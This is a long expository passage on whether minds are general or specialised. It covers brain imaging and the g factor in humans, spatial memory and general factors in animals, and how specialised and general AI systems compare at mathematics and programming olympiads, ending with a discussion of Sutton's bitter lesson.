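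Brain imaging separates language from many other kinds of thinking. In a 2011 study, the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues located each participant's language areas by comparing brain activity while the participant read sentences with activity while they read lists of meaningless words. These areas responded little or not at all to arithmetic, working-memory tasks and music. Some people with severe language loss can still do arithmetic. Rosemary Varley and colleagues (2005) studied three men who could not reliably tell who did what to whom in a sentence but knew that 59 − 13 differs from 13 − 59.

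Other regions, at the front and sides of the brain, are active in many kinds of difficult task. The neuroscientist John Duncan calls them the *multiple-demand network*. In 2013 he, Fedorenko and Nancy Kanwisher gave participants seven tasks, each with an easy and a hard version. The same small regions within each person's brain generally worked harder on the hard version, whether the task involved arithmetic, memory or ignoring distractions. In a later study of 80 patients with brain damage, Duncan, Fedorenko and colleagues found that damage to the multiple-demand network, but not to the language network, predicted poorer performance on tests of solving new problems.

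The brain therefore appears to have both specialised parts and parts that contribute to many kinds of thinking. This resembles Fodor's division between language and central reasoning, but it doesn't show that the multiple-demand network performs one general operation. The smallest region a scanner usually distinguishes contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, which could form many different circuits.

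### The general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Researchers have since found the same pattern across very different mental tests. They summarise it with a *general factor*, or *g*, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among the scores.

*General intelligence predicts reasoning ability even for evolutionarily familiar content* (Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues, 2011) reports results from six tests taken by 112 students at a selective college in Cambridge. All 15 correlations between the tests were positive, from 0.10 to 0.66. To extract the general factor, a computer calculates a number for each test, called its *loading*, so that the product of any two tests' loadings is as close as possible to the correlation between those tests.

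| Test | Loading on g | Share of variance explained by g |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | 0.83 | 69% |
| Mental rotation | 0.73 | 53% |
| Verbal reasoning | 0.65 | 42% |
| Learning word associations | 0.35 | 12% |
| Processing speed | 0.34 | 12% |
| Working memory | 0.31 | 10% |

Multiplying the loadings for abstract patterns (0.83) and mental rotation (0.73) gives a predicted correlation of 0.61, while the observed correlation was 0.66. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variance (the spread in people's scores) that the factor explains.

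These shares average 33%. Kaufman and colleagues report 41.8%, but that number matches a related calculation that also counts some of the variance specific to individual tests. The choice of tests matters even more, since their figure rises to 69.9% with only the first three tests in the table. Researchers commonly report 40–50% for broad sets of tests, and a sample from a selective college may give a lower figure because its students differ less from one another than people in the general population do. In any of these broad sets, much of the variance is specific to particular tests or groups of tests.

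The students also solved selection tasks. g predicted their success best on social exchange, with a correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.36 for safety rules and 0.25 for arbitrary rules. If people detect cheaters with a module that doesn't depend on general intelligence, the correlation for social exchange should have been weak. Kaufman and colleagues attribute the differences mostly to the lower reliability of the other two tests. Adjusting each figure for the reliability of its reasoning test gives about 0.51, 0.44 and 0.36, so reliability explains only part of the gap.

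The students still did much better on rules about social exchange and safety than on arbitrary rules, as Cosmides and Tooby would expect. A module could raise everyone's scores on one kind of problem while general ability affects who does best. Kaufman and colleagues conclude that specialised and general mechanisms work together. Their results count against the inference that general intelligence must be weak if specialised systems exist.

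### How a general factor can arise without a general mechanism

The general factor describes differences between people, and it need not correspond to any one part of the mind. If everyone had an identical general reasoning mechanism, it would produce no differences in scores and therefore no general factor, however much people used it. A general factor can also appear when no such mechanism exists.

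In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that scores on different mental tests can correlate even without a general factor. Suppose the mind has 1,000 independent elements, and each test draws on a random 400 of them. A person's score is the sum of their strengths on those 400. Two tests will share about 160 elements, because 40% of the 400 in one will also be in the other. If each element contributes one unit of variance, each test has a variance of 400 and the two have 160 units in common, so their correlation is 160/400, or 0.4.

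Six such tests produce a general factor that explains 40% of the variance, with a loading of about 0.63 (the square root of 0.4) on each test. Yet only about four of the 1,000 elements are likely to be in all six tests (0.4⁶ × 1,000). A single ability with a loading of 0.63 on every test would produce the same correlations, so we can't tell from the correlations alone which explanation is right.

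However, Thomson's model does not support the idea of a mind made of wholly separate specialists. In the model, test scores correlate because each test uses a large share of the mind's elements, so any two tests have many elements in common. If each test used a random 5% of the elements, the correlation would be only 0.05. Separate modules could still produce correlated scores if something outside them, such as a genetic mutation or poor health, affected them all. Carruthers's modules could also produce correlated scores because he allows them to share parts.

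The psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, called *mutualism*. Abilities start out independent but help one another grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from books, for example, and reading improves vocabulary. In a simple version with two abilities, each ends up at its own natural limit plus a fraction *m* of the other:

x₁ = K₁ + m × x₂

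x₂ = K₂ + m × x₁

If a child's natural limits are 10 and 5 and *m* is 0.2, the abilities settle at about 11.5 and 7.3. Across many children whose two limits are unrelated but vary equally, the final abilities correlate at 2*m*/(1 + *m*²), or about 0.38. Here the general factor results from development, so it should become stronger as children's abilities influence one another.

Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway's *process overlap theory* (2016) is closer to the evidence from brain imaging. They argue that each test uses several processes. Some are specific to a subject, such as words or space, but others, such as controlling attention, are needed in many tests. Weak attention can limit performance even when the specific skill is strong. If a person has a 90% chance of handling the spatial part of a problem and a 50% chance of keeping track of its steps, their chance of doing both, and so solving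 it, is only 45%. The same weakness would lower their score on a verbal problem, so spatial and verbal scores would correlate across people. The multiple-demand network may carry out some of these shared processes, but Kovacs and Conway propose several such processes and don't treat g itself as an ability.

A general factor is therefore good evidence that performances are connected, but weak evidence about what connects them. (The same caution applies to the general factors that researchers report in animals and in AI models.)

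### Expertise and transfer

Tests of intelligence mostly measure how people handle unfamiliar problems, but much of what people do depends on years of practice. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, distinguish having many capabilities from being intelligent. A calculator is capable, but it can't adapt its method for one calculation to something new. An intelligent mind does "more with less" by finding a few simple ideas and applying them widely through analogy. Their main example is the inverse square law, which says that an effect falls to a quarter when the distance from its source doubles. Physicists use the same idea for gravity, electric forces and sound.

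Krakauer and colleagues also point out how quickly people learn from words. In an experiment they cite, monkeys and people learned pairs of symbols by trial and error, and their brains formed similar patterns of activity. People given a verbal explanation could form such a pattern in minutes. Krakauer and colleagues think language models have many capabilities but have not yet shown this kind of intelligence.

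In *Emergence is Overrated*, the philosopher Daniel Kilov (2026) replied that most human thinking would fail the same test. He argues that people mostly do "more with more", by storing many narrow routines. He relies first on experiments by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak (1980). Participants had to work out how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had already read about a general who sent his army to a fortress in small groups along different roads, because a large force would have set off mines.

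Most of them did not make the connection without a hint. Only 3 of 15 people (20%) found the solution in one experiment, and 35–43% did in another. When the experimenters told people to use the story, everyone solved the problem in one experiment, and 76% found a complete or partial solution in another. In a 1991 study by Laura Novick and Holyoak, students learned a method for arranging plants in a garden and then had to apply it to a marching band or packets of cookies. Only 50–68% succeeded, even when the experimenters told them which numbers corresponded.

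Kilov adds evidence that expertise is narrow. Chess experts remember real positions far better than beginners, but lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, the better players had more trouble adapting. Kilov thinks experts seem flexible because they have met so many situations that few are new to them.

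He even attributes some repeated scientific breakthroughs to luck. If 10,000 people each toss a coin 20 times, he writes, about ten will get at least 15 heads. The correct number is about 207, which strengthens his point, but the comparison doesn't show how much of any scientist's success is luck.

The transfer experiments leave out part of what people can do. Participants who failed without a hint often succeeded with one, so their main difficulty was noticing that the story was relevant. Gick and Holyoak found in 1983 that people who first compared two different stories with the same solution were considerably more likely to use it without a hint. The 50–68% in the study of mathematical problems is also hard to interpret unless we know how many students could have solved the new problems without the lesson.

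Comparisons between experts and novices also miss abilities that both groups share. Radiologists and other people can all understand the instruction to find Waldo, although none of them had a routine for that experiment. Reading, arithmetic and ordinary language transfer to so many tasks that researchers looking for transfer take them for granted.

Kilov concludes that an "archipelago of experts", millions of specialised AI modules with few connections between them, should count as general intelligence if human expertise does. His evidence supports the claim that high skill is usually narrow, but a human expert can also learn new skills. A radiologist can learn bridge, even if reading X-rays doesn't help. A collection of specialised AI systems could match this ability only if it also produced new specialists when needed, as Drexler proposed.

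## Animal minds: specialised skills and general ability across species

Comparing species shows whether an animal with one outstanding skill also thinks better in general, and whether it is worse at something else. Studies of people can't easily show this, because minds differ much less between people than between species.

### Spatial memory in food-storing birds

Four related bird species on the San Francisco Peaks in Arizona hide pine seeds in autumn. Clark's nutcrackers live highest up, where there is little else to eat in winter, and pinyon jays also depend heavily on their stores. Western scrub-jays and Mexican jays live lower down and need theirs less. Balda and Kamil, in *Linking Life Zones, Life History Traits, Ecology, and Spatial Cognition*, predicted that the two species that depend most on stored seeds would have the best spatial memory.

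In the basic test, a bird hid seeds in sand-filled holes in the floor of a room. The experimenters then removed all signs of digging. A week later, they let the bird back in and recorded how many of the holes it searched contained a seed. A species might do badly in one test because it dislikes the apparatus, so the experimenters also used other kinds of test.

| What the birds had to remember | Result |
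|---|---|
| Where they had hidden seeds a week earlier | Nutcrackers and pinyon jays beat scrub-jays |
| Where they had hidden seeds 10 to 250 days earlier | Nutcrackers and pinyon jays beat scrub-jays and Mexican jays |
| Which holes they had emptied five minutes earlier | Nutcrackers and pinyon jays beat scrub-jays and Mexican jays |
| Where a spot had appeared on a screen | Nutcrackers beat all three jays |
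| Which colour had appeared on a screen | No significant differences |
| Where another bird of their species had hidden seeds | Pinyon jays and Mexican jays did as well as the birds that hid them, but nutcrackers did not |

The two screen tests are the most informative because they used the same birds and almost the same procedure. Nutcrackers led on locations but not on colours, whereas they should have led on both if they were cleverer in general or calmer in a laboratory. Their advantage appeared on a screen, so it is not limited to seeds. They can also learn spatial rules: nutcrackers trained to dig halfway between two landmarks still found the midpoint when the landmarks were at distances they had not met in training. Their specialisation therefore covers spatial information rather than a single task.

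Sharper perception doesn't explain the advantage. Gibson and Kamil (2005), in *The fine-grained spatial abilities of three seed-caching corvids*, found that scrub-jays and pinyon jays were better than nutcrackers at telling similar distances apart. Differences in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, are a more likely explanation. According to *Adding the neuro to cognition*, a review of research on food storing, damage to the hippocampus impairs food-storing chickadees' ability to find their stores. The size of the hippocampus also varies between species in relation to food storing.

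However, nutcrackers don't do best on every spatial test. In *A comparison of four corvid species*, Gould-Beierle (2000) used a maze in which some food locations stayed the same and others changed from trial to trial. Pinyon jays and scrub-jays did better than nutcrackers, which did no better than jackdaws, a species that doesn't store food. The birds may have used different strategies, or memories of the fixed and changing locations may have interfered with each other.

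### General factors within a species

Researchers look for general ability within a species much as they do in people, by giving many individuals the same set of tests. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues gave 56 mice five learning tasks, including a water maze and a test of telling smells apart, and found that a general factor accounted for 38% of the variance. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* gives about 40% as typical of such studies, and lists reports of a general factor in mice, dogs, primates and some birds. The primates include cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys tested on a wide range of tasks in *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009). *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) added pigeons, which are useful because researchers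 often give them tasks similar to those used with people and other primates.

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed this evidence and concluded that it is consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. They also argued that many apparent modules are products of general learning. For example, chimpanzees from communities that use tools automatically see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities do not. Burkart and colleagues call such learned habits *secondary modules*, and distinguish them from *primary modules*, which evolved for a particular problem and develop without being taught. Both are fast and effortless, so speed and ease alone can't show that a skill evolved for its present use.

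The journal published the review with 28 commentaries. The title of one, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence* by Arden and Zietsch (2017), states the main statistical objection. Positive correlations can have several causes, as Thomson had shown for human tests. Arden and Zietsch also questioned the ranking of species by cognitive ability. Other commentators complained that the review used "general intelligence" in several different senses. Burkart and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism, since they wanted researchers to check whether a general factor in animals reflects flexibility and reasoning. They thought rodent studies increasingly checked this, but primate and bird studies rarely did.

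One way to test whether different abilities share a process is to train one and see whether others improve. In 2010, Light, Matzel and colleagues trained mice on a task that placed heavy demands on working memory, and the mice then did better on a set of other learning tasks. This is stronger evidence of a shared process than a correlation, because the experimenters trained one ability and measured the effect on others.

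Correlations between animals' cognitive abilities are weak. In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) combined 555 of them and found an average of 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which means that performance on one task explains only about 3% of the variance in another.

This seems hard to reconcile with a general factor that explains 40%, but the two figures fit together when there are few tasks. If every pair of *k* tasks has a correlation of *r*, the first component (the dimension that captures most variance in one standard method) explains

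(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

of the total. With four tasks and a correlation of 0.185, this is 39%. Even four completely unrelated tasks would give 25%, because the component must explain at least as much as one task's share. With ten tasks, a correlation of 0.185 gives only 27%. A figure of 40% from a short set of animal tests is therefore much weaker evidence than the same figure from a long set of human tests.

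Small samples add to the uncertainty. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, notes that comparable studies typically test fewer than 20 animals. With 20 animals, an observed correlation of 0.185 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.28 to 0.58.

But low correlations could also mean that the tests are unreliable. In the pheasant study, even similar colour tasks were mostly weakly correlated. If half the variance in each test is random error, the average correlation of 0.185 found by Poirier and colleagues implies a true correlation of 0.185 / 0.5, or 0.37. Their average is good evidence that current tests don't reveal a strong general factor in animals, but weaker evidence that no such factor exists.

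The results also depend on which tasks researchers choose. Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task*, gave wild Australian magpies three tasks about the physical world and one in which they had to learn by watching another bird. Magpies that did well on one physical task tended to do well on the others, but the social task formed a separate component. Without the social task, the magpies might have seemed to have one general ability. But a single social task can't show whether magpies have a broad social ability, because it may differ from the physical tasks for some reason other than being social.

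*Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* (2024), the most recent work on dogs, reports a general factor common to several abilities. It rightly describes this factor as only a statistical construct until further tests show what it represents.

### General factors across species

A general factor within a species describes differences between its members, while a general factor across species describes differences between their averages. Either can exist without the other. Suppose one animal scores 1 on a memory test and 3 on a tool-use test, and another of the same species scores 3 and 1. Two animals of a second species score 5 and 7, and 7 and 5. The second species averages 6 on both tests and the first averages 2, yet within each species, the animal with the better memory is worse at using tools.

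*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that neither factor measures how general a single animal's abilities are. An animal could do equally well on every test even if scores across its population show no general factor.

In *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006) combined published experiments of nine types to compare groups of primates. Some genera did better overall, and great apes outperformed the other groups, but no genus did especially well on particular types of experiment. If primate minds were mainly collections of separate specialisations, different genera should have excelled at different types.

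Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, compared 62 primate species using records of natural behaviour instead of laboratory tests. They counted reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and *extractive foraging* (getting food out of shells, soil or other hiding places), and adjusted the counts for how much researchers had studied each species. Species that scored high on one measure tended to score high on the others, and one factor explained about 65% of the variance. Species with higher scores on this factor also tended to have larger brains and to do better in laboratory learning tests. Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, found that species differed most in the abilities most closely tied to the general factor.

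A few groups may account for much of this pattern. Chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans and capuchin monkeys provide 96% of recorded cases of primate tool use, according to *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates*. Species in the same group also inherit much from a common ancestor, so they are not independent evidence. One observation can also count several times, because a monkey that invents a way to open nuts with a stone is innovating, using a tool and extracting food.

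Direct tests of several species give more mixed results. In *A Modular Mind*, Federica Amici and colleagues reanalysed individual results from seven primate species on tasks that included memory and self-control. Species and task type each explained about 17% of the variance, while differences between individuals explained little. The species effect fits the results of Deaner and colleagues but does not support a strong general factor within species.

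### Children and apes

In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tests covered space, quantity, and cause and effect. For example, participants had to find a hidden reward after it had moved, or choose the larger of two amounts. The social tests covered communicating, learning by watching, and understanding what someone was looking at or trying to do.

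The children and chimpanzees both succeeded on about 68% of the physical trials, compared with 59% for the orangutans. On the social trials, the children succeeded on about 74% and the apes on 33–36%. The gap was especially large in a test where participants watched a person solve a problem and then tried it themselves. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports that Herrmann and colleagues found no support in these results for the idea that people simply have more general intelligence, which would have put the children ahead on both kinds of test.

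According to the *cultural intelligence hypothesis*, people have specialised social skills that develop early and lead to a very broad ability, because they let people learn everything else from others. A child who can follow a teacher's attention and copy a method can learn counting, tool use and eventually physics.

People may instead have greater general ability, which shows first in social tasks because small children spend much of their time with other people. Results from older children fit both explanations. In 2014 Victoria Wobber and colleagues compared children aged two to four with chimpanzees and bonobos of the same ages. The two-year-olds matched the apes on physical tasks, but the four-year-olds were ahead, and the children's lead on social tasks had grown. The children may have learned about the physical world through their social skills, or general ability may have taken longer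 to affect their physical scores.

Burkart and colleagues combine the two ideas. Social learning almost always requires individual learning too, because an animal that has watched a skill still has to practise it. They argue that natural selection for social learning would therefore also have favoured general ability. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution* raises a difficulty for explanations based on culture. A baboon's foraging skill at one year old predicts its lifetime success, and at that age it has had little time to learn from its group.

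The comparison between children and apes may also exaggerate the social gap, because the experimenters were human and the tests relied on human ways of pointing and demonstrating. When Vanessa Schmitt and colleagues gave the same tests to macaques and baboons in 2012, the monkeys did about as well as the great apes on most of them, despite their much smaller brains. Schmitt's team suggested that tests designed around human skills may miss real differences between other species. The ravens took an adapted version of the tests, and at only four months old they also scored much like adult great apes on many of them. A raven's brain weighs roughly 15 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400, and their structures are very different.

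### Trade-offs and the cost of brains

On The Technium, Kelly used the squirrel, which remembers thousands of acorns, as an example of an animal that combines an outstanding ability with weak ones, but this doesn't show that the squirrel's memory caused its weaknesses. Nutcrackers have excellent spatial memory, yet their memory for colours was not significantly worse than that of three jay species. Great apes outperformed other primates overall, which is stronger evidence against the claim that minds always gain one ability at the expense of another.

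If all animals had the same total mental resources to divide among *k* equally variable abilities, the average correlation between those abilities would be −1/(*k* − 1), or −0.25 for five abilities. Poirier and colleagues found a positive average correlation of 0.185. Trade-offs within each animal are still possible, because some animals may have more resources than others. A healthy, well-fed animal may do better at everything than a sick one, even if each could improve one ability only by neglecting another.

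Researchers have found some signs of trade-offs between mental abilities. Mountain chickadees at high elevations depend more on stored food than those lower down. In 2017 Rebecca Croston and colleagues found that the high-elevation birds adapted less well when a feeder's location changed. Strong memories may make it harder to replace old information, though the two groups of birds also differ in other ways.

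Other trade-offs are between mental ability and bodily functions such as digestion and reproduction, rather than between one mental ability and another. In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for larger or smaller brains. Large-brained females did better on a test of learning about numbers, but the large-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer young in their first brood.

These drawbacks help explain why evolution may favour specialists even where a general mind would be more capable. Burkart and colleagues point out that general abilities may require a disproportionate amount of brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy, and that they produce useful behaviour less reliably than specialised responses do. A nutcracker has to find enough food each winter to keep its brain running, and a larger brain that helped only in rare emergencies might not be worth the extra food. AI developers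 have to pay for energy too, but a model doesn't have to find its own energy while it learns, and developers can pay for a larger model if they expect enough people to use it.

Evolution also modifies the brains animals already have, whereas AI developers can start again with a new design. Burkart and colleagues report that new abilities mostly reuse existing brain tissue instead of adding separate parts, so some connections between animal abilities may be accidents of ancestry. Developers can also copy what a model has learned, but a young nutcracker has to learn for itself where it hid its seeds.

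## Mathematics and programming contests: specialised systems against general models

AI developers can build a specialised system and a general model for the same task and see which does better, whereas biologists can only compare the animals that evolution produced. Mathematics and programming contests suit this comparison because the organisers write new problems each year, so a model can't have memorised the answers, and strong human contestants take the same test.

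### The 2024 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest in which school students have two sessions of four and a half hours each to solve six problems in algebra, number theory, geometry and combinatorics (counting and arranging things). Each full proof earns seven points, so the highest score is 42.

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes two systems that the company built for mathematics and tried on the problems that year. The first, AlphaProof, writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, AlphaProof might first propose writing the numbers as 2*a* and 2*b*. Lean accepts this step and displays what remains to be proved, that 2*a* + 2*b* is twice some whole number. AlphaProof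 then supplies *a* + *b*, which completes the proof. Olympiad problems allow far more steps at each point, and most don't lead to a proof, so a language model suggests promising ones. AlphaProof searches through these using the method of AlphaZero, an earlier system that taught itself chess and Go. It trains on each proof it finds, which helps it with harder problems.

People have written relatively little mathematics in Lean, so Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language. This produced some 80 million formal statements, according to a summary by Nature Asia (2025). Even a mistranslated problem gave AlphaProof something to prove or disprove. During the contest, it also generated variations of the problems and practised on them.

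The second system, AlphaGeometry 2, combines a language model with an engine that applies the rules of geometry. The engine deduces every fact it can from the diagram. If that doesn't prove the conclusion, the language model suggests an extra point or line and the engine tries again. In a triangle with two equal sides, for example, adding the midpoint of the third side splits the triangle into two with matching sides, so the angles at the base must be equal. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the 2024 geometry problem in 19 seconds by adding one such point.

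AlphaGeometry2 can work only on problems that its formal language can express. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that this language covers 88% of the IMO's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66% for the first AlphaGeometry. The system solved 84% of the full set, or about 95% of the problems it could express.

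Together the two systems scored 28 points, one below the threshold for a gold medal. AlphaProof solved three problems, including one that only five of the 609 contestants solved, but neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. People had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

### General models in 2025 and 2026

A year later, Google DeepMind used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which a general language model explores several solutions at once before answering. The model read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit. It solved five problems and scored 35 points, exactly the gold threshold. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that IMO coordinators graded the proofs by the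 same criteria as the students' work.

OpenAI had announced the same score two days earlier for an unreleased model that also worked in ordinary language, without internet access. But OpenAI had not entered the contest, and three former gold medallists graded its proofs. The IMO confirmed only Google DeepMind's result, as Davies (2025) reported.

Ordinary customers could not use these models. The models tested for *MathArena* (2025), a project that evaluates AI on new competitions, all scored below 40% on the same problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* still describes the gold medals as unsurprising, because the best available model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had solved one problem when given four attempts and earned partial credit on others.

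In 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced a perfect score of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Only seven of the 666 students matched it, according to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). The companies received the problems after the students had finished, and they had to submit solutions within a time limit and without human help. Deedy Das, an investor at Menlo Ventures, separately gave the problems to four other systems and reported that all scored 42. Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026) notes that AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded Das's test, although one of the four systems came from Anthropic.

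| Year | System | Score | Time | Graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | Up to three days for some problems | Two prominent mathematicians, using IMO rules |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | Same as students | IMO coordinators |
| 2025 | OpenAI's unreleased model | 35 | Same as students | Three former gold medallists |
| 2026 | Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | Fixed limit | IMO organisers, by the companies' account |
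| 2026 | Systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math | 42 | Not reported | AI agents |

Official grading shows that the proofs are correct, but not how a company produced them. Luong and Lockhart note that the IMO did not validate Google DeepMind's model or methods. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) reports that the two Chinese companies had not published enough detail to compare their models' size, computing power or number of attempts. The perfect scores are therefore weaker evidence about general models than the 2025 results, for which the developers described at least part of the method.

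### The programming olympiad

OpenAI has made a closer comparison in programming by testing a general model, a specialised version of that model and a later general model. At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), contestants write programs that must pass hidden tests. Each of the six problems is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks of varying difficulty, and contestants may submit up to 50 solutions to each problem.

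OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) starts with o1, a general model trained to reason at length before answering. For the 2024 olympiad, OpenAI trained o1 further on programming and surrounded it with strategies that its engineers had designed for the contest. They called the result o1-ioi. It worked in four stages:

1. The engineers split each problem into its subtasks, and the model wrote 10,000 programs for each one.
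2. The model also wrote test inputs. Programs that gave the same output on all of them went into the same group.
3. A scoring system ranked the groups, partly by how their programs did on the tests. The engineers had tuned it on earlier olympiads.
4. The system submitted the best program from the best group, starting with the hardest subtasks, until it had solved them or used all 50 submissions.

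Grouping programs by their output helps because correct programs must give the same answer, while incorrect ones often give different answers. If three programs out of five output 12 and the others output 11 and 15, the first three are more likely to be correct, unless they share a mistake.

OpenAI measured what each addition contributed on past contests from CodeForces, a competition website that gives programmers ratings similar to those in chess.

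| System | Rating | Percentile of human competitors |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1,807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2,214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2,724 | 99.8th |

The specialised version, o1-ioi, was rated 541 points above o1, and more than half of that gain came from a simple rule that rejected programs failing the examples printed with the problem. The later general model, o3, was rated another 510 points higher without using any of the contest strategies. On an Elo scale, a lead of *d* points gives an expected chance of winning of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so o3 should finish ahead of o1-ioi about 95% of the time.

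The olympiad scores follow the same order. o1-ioi competed live and scored 213 out of 600, about the middle of the field. With 50 randomly chosen submissions, it would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it would have scored 362, just above the gold threshold of about 360. OpenAI later tested o3 on the same problems, which were newer than its training data, and o3 scored 396 with the normal limit of 50 submissions per problem.

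o3 had learned to do part of what the engineers had designed for o1-ioi. On problems where an answer was hard to check, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared its output with that of the fast one. People still chose which of its solutions to submit, but their rule was much simpler. They took the 50 out of 1,024 on which o3 had spent the most computation.

Two years later, a specialised system set the record. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team adapted Nvidia's general Nemotron models to programming contests. Their largest system scored 535.4 on the 2026 olympiad problems, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. It ran during the contest under the same time and submission limits as the contestants, but the organisers did not supervise the run,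 and it used as many as 760 advanced processors.

People again designed part of its method. In each of five rounds, the model wrote hundreds of programs, submitted ten that differed from one another, and used their scores to improve the next batch. The contribution of specialised training is easier to see when each model gets only one attempt per problem. The table gives single-attempt scores on the 2025 olympiad, as percentages of full marks.

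| Base model | Before specialised training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano (3 billion parameters active at a time) | 21.7% | 48.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (55 billion active) | 45.5% | 50.7% |
| Ultra, trained on solutions from GLM-5.2 | 45.5% | 59.4% |
| GLM-5.2, a general model | 66.0% | – |

Specialised training let the small model outperform a general one with about 18 times as many active parameters. But the best specialised model still did worse than GLM-5.2, the general model whose solutions it had learned from. The record came mainly from repeated attempts, which raised the score of the Ultra model trained on another model's solutions from 304 points to 502 in the 2025 tests. Specialised training had added only about 31 points. Ficek and colleagues did not test GLM-5.2 with the same procedure, so their results can't show whether a specialised model was needed.

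They also made adjustments for the 2026 contest alone, such as writing 1,000 programs in the last round instead of 200. Five later runs without this procedure averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The score from the unsupervised live run falls within that range, so the extra tuning may have added little.

### What the bitter lesson claims

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton argued that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He meant search and learning, because both keep improving as computing power becomes cheaper. He described how researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helped at first. Progress then levelled off, and a method that relied on more search or learning eventually overtook the system. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

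Sutton's claim is about how a system gets its abilities, not how many it has. AlphaGo Zero fits the lesson even though it could only play Go. AlphaProof fits it too, because it learned mostly from its own search for proofs. Gemini, which overtook AlphaProof at the olympiad, also relied on search and learning, so the result doesn't simply repeat Sutton's pattern. It adds something he did not claim, that a model trained on a very broad range of text could do better than a system that trained for weeks on formal mathematics alone.

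The move from o1-ioi to o3 fits the pattern better, because the engineers' strategies helped until further training made them unnecessary. However, o3 also had more training than o1-ioi, and OpenAI did not spend the same additional resources on a specialised successor. This is the problem described with Kelly's trade-offs, where a new general model beats an old specialist partly because it has a larger budget. The comparison shows that general models can overtake contest specialists, but not that they make better use of the same resources.

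Geometry is a partial exception. In AlphaGeometry, a trained language model chooses which points to add to a diagram. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that adding points at random solved 25 of 30 past olympiad problems, about as many as the first AlphaGeometry, and that choosing them by hand-written rules solved 28. The random method's success supports Sutton, because it relies on search with a fast engine. But the rules, which draw on human knowledge, solved three more problems in a field where learning had been expected to supply the ideas.

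### How general the training was

Developers trained the general models heavily on mathematics and code. Google DeepMind gave its 2025 model extra training on theorem proving and multi-step problems, a collection of good solutions, and hints about how to approach the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The Decoder reported that Vinay Ramasesh, a researcher at the company, later said a version without the IMO material could reach the same score. OpenAI described its model as the same kind it trained for language, coding and science, but released few details to check this against.

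So these models could do many kinds of task, but their developers had not divided the training equally among subjects. The uneven training matters more for the argument about transfer than for customers, who still get one model that can write a proof and translate a letter. The model's success in mathematics can't show that learning to translate helped, or that training on proofs improved anything else. OpenAI found that o3 was also much better than o1 at repairing faults in real software, which suggests that its gains extended beyond contests, but not that they extended beyond programming.

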